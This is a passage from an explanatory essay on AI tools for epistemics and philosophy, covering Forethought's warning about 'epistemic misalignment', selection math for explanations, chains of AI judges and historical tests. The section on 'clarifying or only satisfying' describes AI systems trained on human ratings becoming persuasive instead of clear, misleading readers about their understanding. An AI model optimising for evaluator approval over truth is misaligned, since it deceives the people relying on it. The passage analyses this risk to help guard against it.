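Philosophy adds another difficulty, because the method relies on people's sense of what is plausible. That works for huskies because people already know that a breed doesn't depend on the background of a photograph. For the dust specks, the two rules about gut feelings fit all the checkable questions equally well, so the choice between them would depend on the first term. People who think small harms add up would probably find one rule more plausible, and people who disagree would probably prefer the other. Both sides could use the method to find exactly which assumption they disagree about, and to learn lessons from far more evidence than they could read, but not to determine whose assumption is right.

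### Clarifying or only satisfying

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* warns of "epistemic misalignment", in which powerful tools steer people away from the truth without their noticing. Like an evaluator-pleaser, such a tool can mislead people without any intent to deceive. According to the article, AI systems will probably do more and more of the work of developing reasoning tools, so anyone with enough computing power could improve them quickly. If developers can't measure quality, progress may just stall. The greater danger is that they use a flawed measure that is still good enough to keep making the tools more powerful.

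Forethought worries about this most in conceptual research. People are bad at telling in the moment whether an explanation has clarified something or only feels satisfying. If developers reward an AI for explanations that people find helpful, they may get a very persuasive AI.

Stronger selection makes the problem worse. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 explanations of a concept and readers choose the one they rate highest. Each rating is the sum of two independent qualities, how clear the explanation really is and how satisfying it feels. The table shows how far above average the top-rated explanation would be on each quality, in standard deviations of that quality.

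| What readers respond to | Clarity | Power to satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity only | 3.2 | 0 |
| Both, varying equally | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Both, with satisfaction varying three times as much | 1.0 | 3.1 |

Even in the last row, readers get a clearer explanation than average. This fits Forethought's view that tools can become fairly useful before this problem matters. But the explanation is far more satisfying than it is clear, so readers will overestimate how much they understand. If the most satisfying explanations tend to be less clear, for example because they leave out the difficulties, the top-rated one could be worse than average.

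Forethought admits it has no clear picture of a solution. It suggests theoretical work on what it would mean for a tool to be well calibrated where nobody knows the answers, and practical work on how current tools fail. It also suggests looking for training methods that researchers have some reason to expect will lead towards the truth, such as having AIs compete with copies of themselves. Developers could start recording researchers' internal discussions now, to use as training data later. That would partly address Dai's worry that AIs have too few examples of how people come up with ideas, though it would miss whatever people don't say aloud.

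If AIs are used as judges, errors in the first judge may also grow as later AIs learn from it. Adelstein proposes what he calls an escalating ladder, in which philosophers would grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, the best of those AIs would grade the next generation, and so on. He argues that people can recognise better philosophy than they can write. But if each generation keeps 95% of the previous one's sound standards and never recovers the rest, only about 60% remain after ten generations (0.95¹⁰). The ladder works only if later judges correct more errors than they add. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Adelstein for a Forethought podcast, doubted that this kind of self-evaluation works as well as it would need to.

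Researchers could test part of this on old philosophical mistakes. They could give the definition of knowledge as justified true belief to a model trained only on text from before 1931, and see whether it finds counterexamples like Gettier's. They could also ask people or AI judges who have never heard of Gettier to rate such counterexamples alongside bad objections that sound equally clever. In the first test, the training text could already include a similar case that Bertrand Russell published in 1912, and current models trained only on historical text may be too weak for the task. Both tests also assume that what philosophers now accept is true, and cover only disputes that philosophers have largely settled.

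People could also agree on methods before they know which answers the methods will give. Forethought points out in its 2024 list of project ideas that nobody yet knows which side AI will favour in many controversies, so both sides may now be willing to accept a method that the losing side would later reject. Agreeing early would stop people from judging a method by whether they like its conclusions, but both sides could still agree on a bad method.

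A reader commented on Forethought's 2026 article to ask why it barely mentioned metaphilosophy. The reader thought people might get lucky and avoid a catastrophic philosophical mistake without solving metaphilosophy, but could be justifiably confident that they had avoided one only if they solved it. Someone who appears to be one of the article's authors replied that the aim was to make things somewhat better without reaching high confidence, and that even solving metaphilosophy might not be enough, because people might not care about doing philosophy well.

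The reader worried that AI companies would take such proposals to mean that the problem is under control, and asked for a sentence or two about the remaining risk. An assistant advising the donor on colds and deaths could similarly add that its check for invalid inferences has a good record on other questions, and that the figure of 21,000 depends on an assumption nobody knows how to test.
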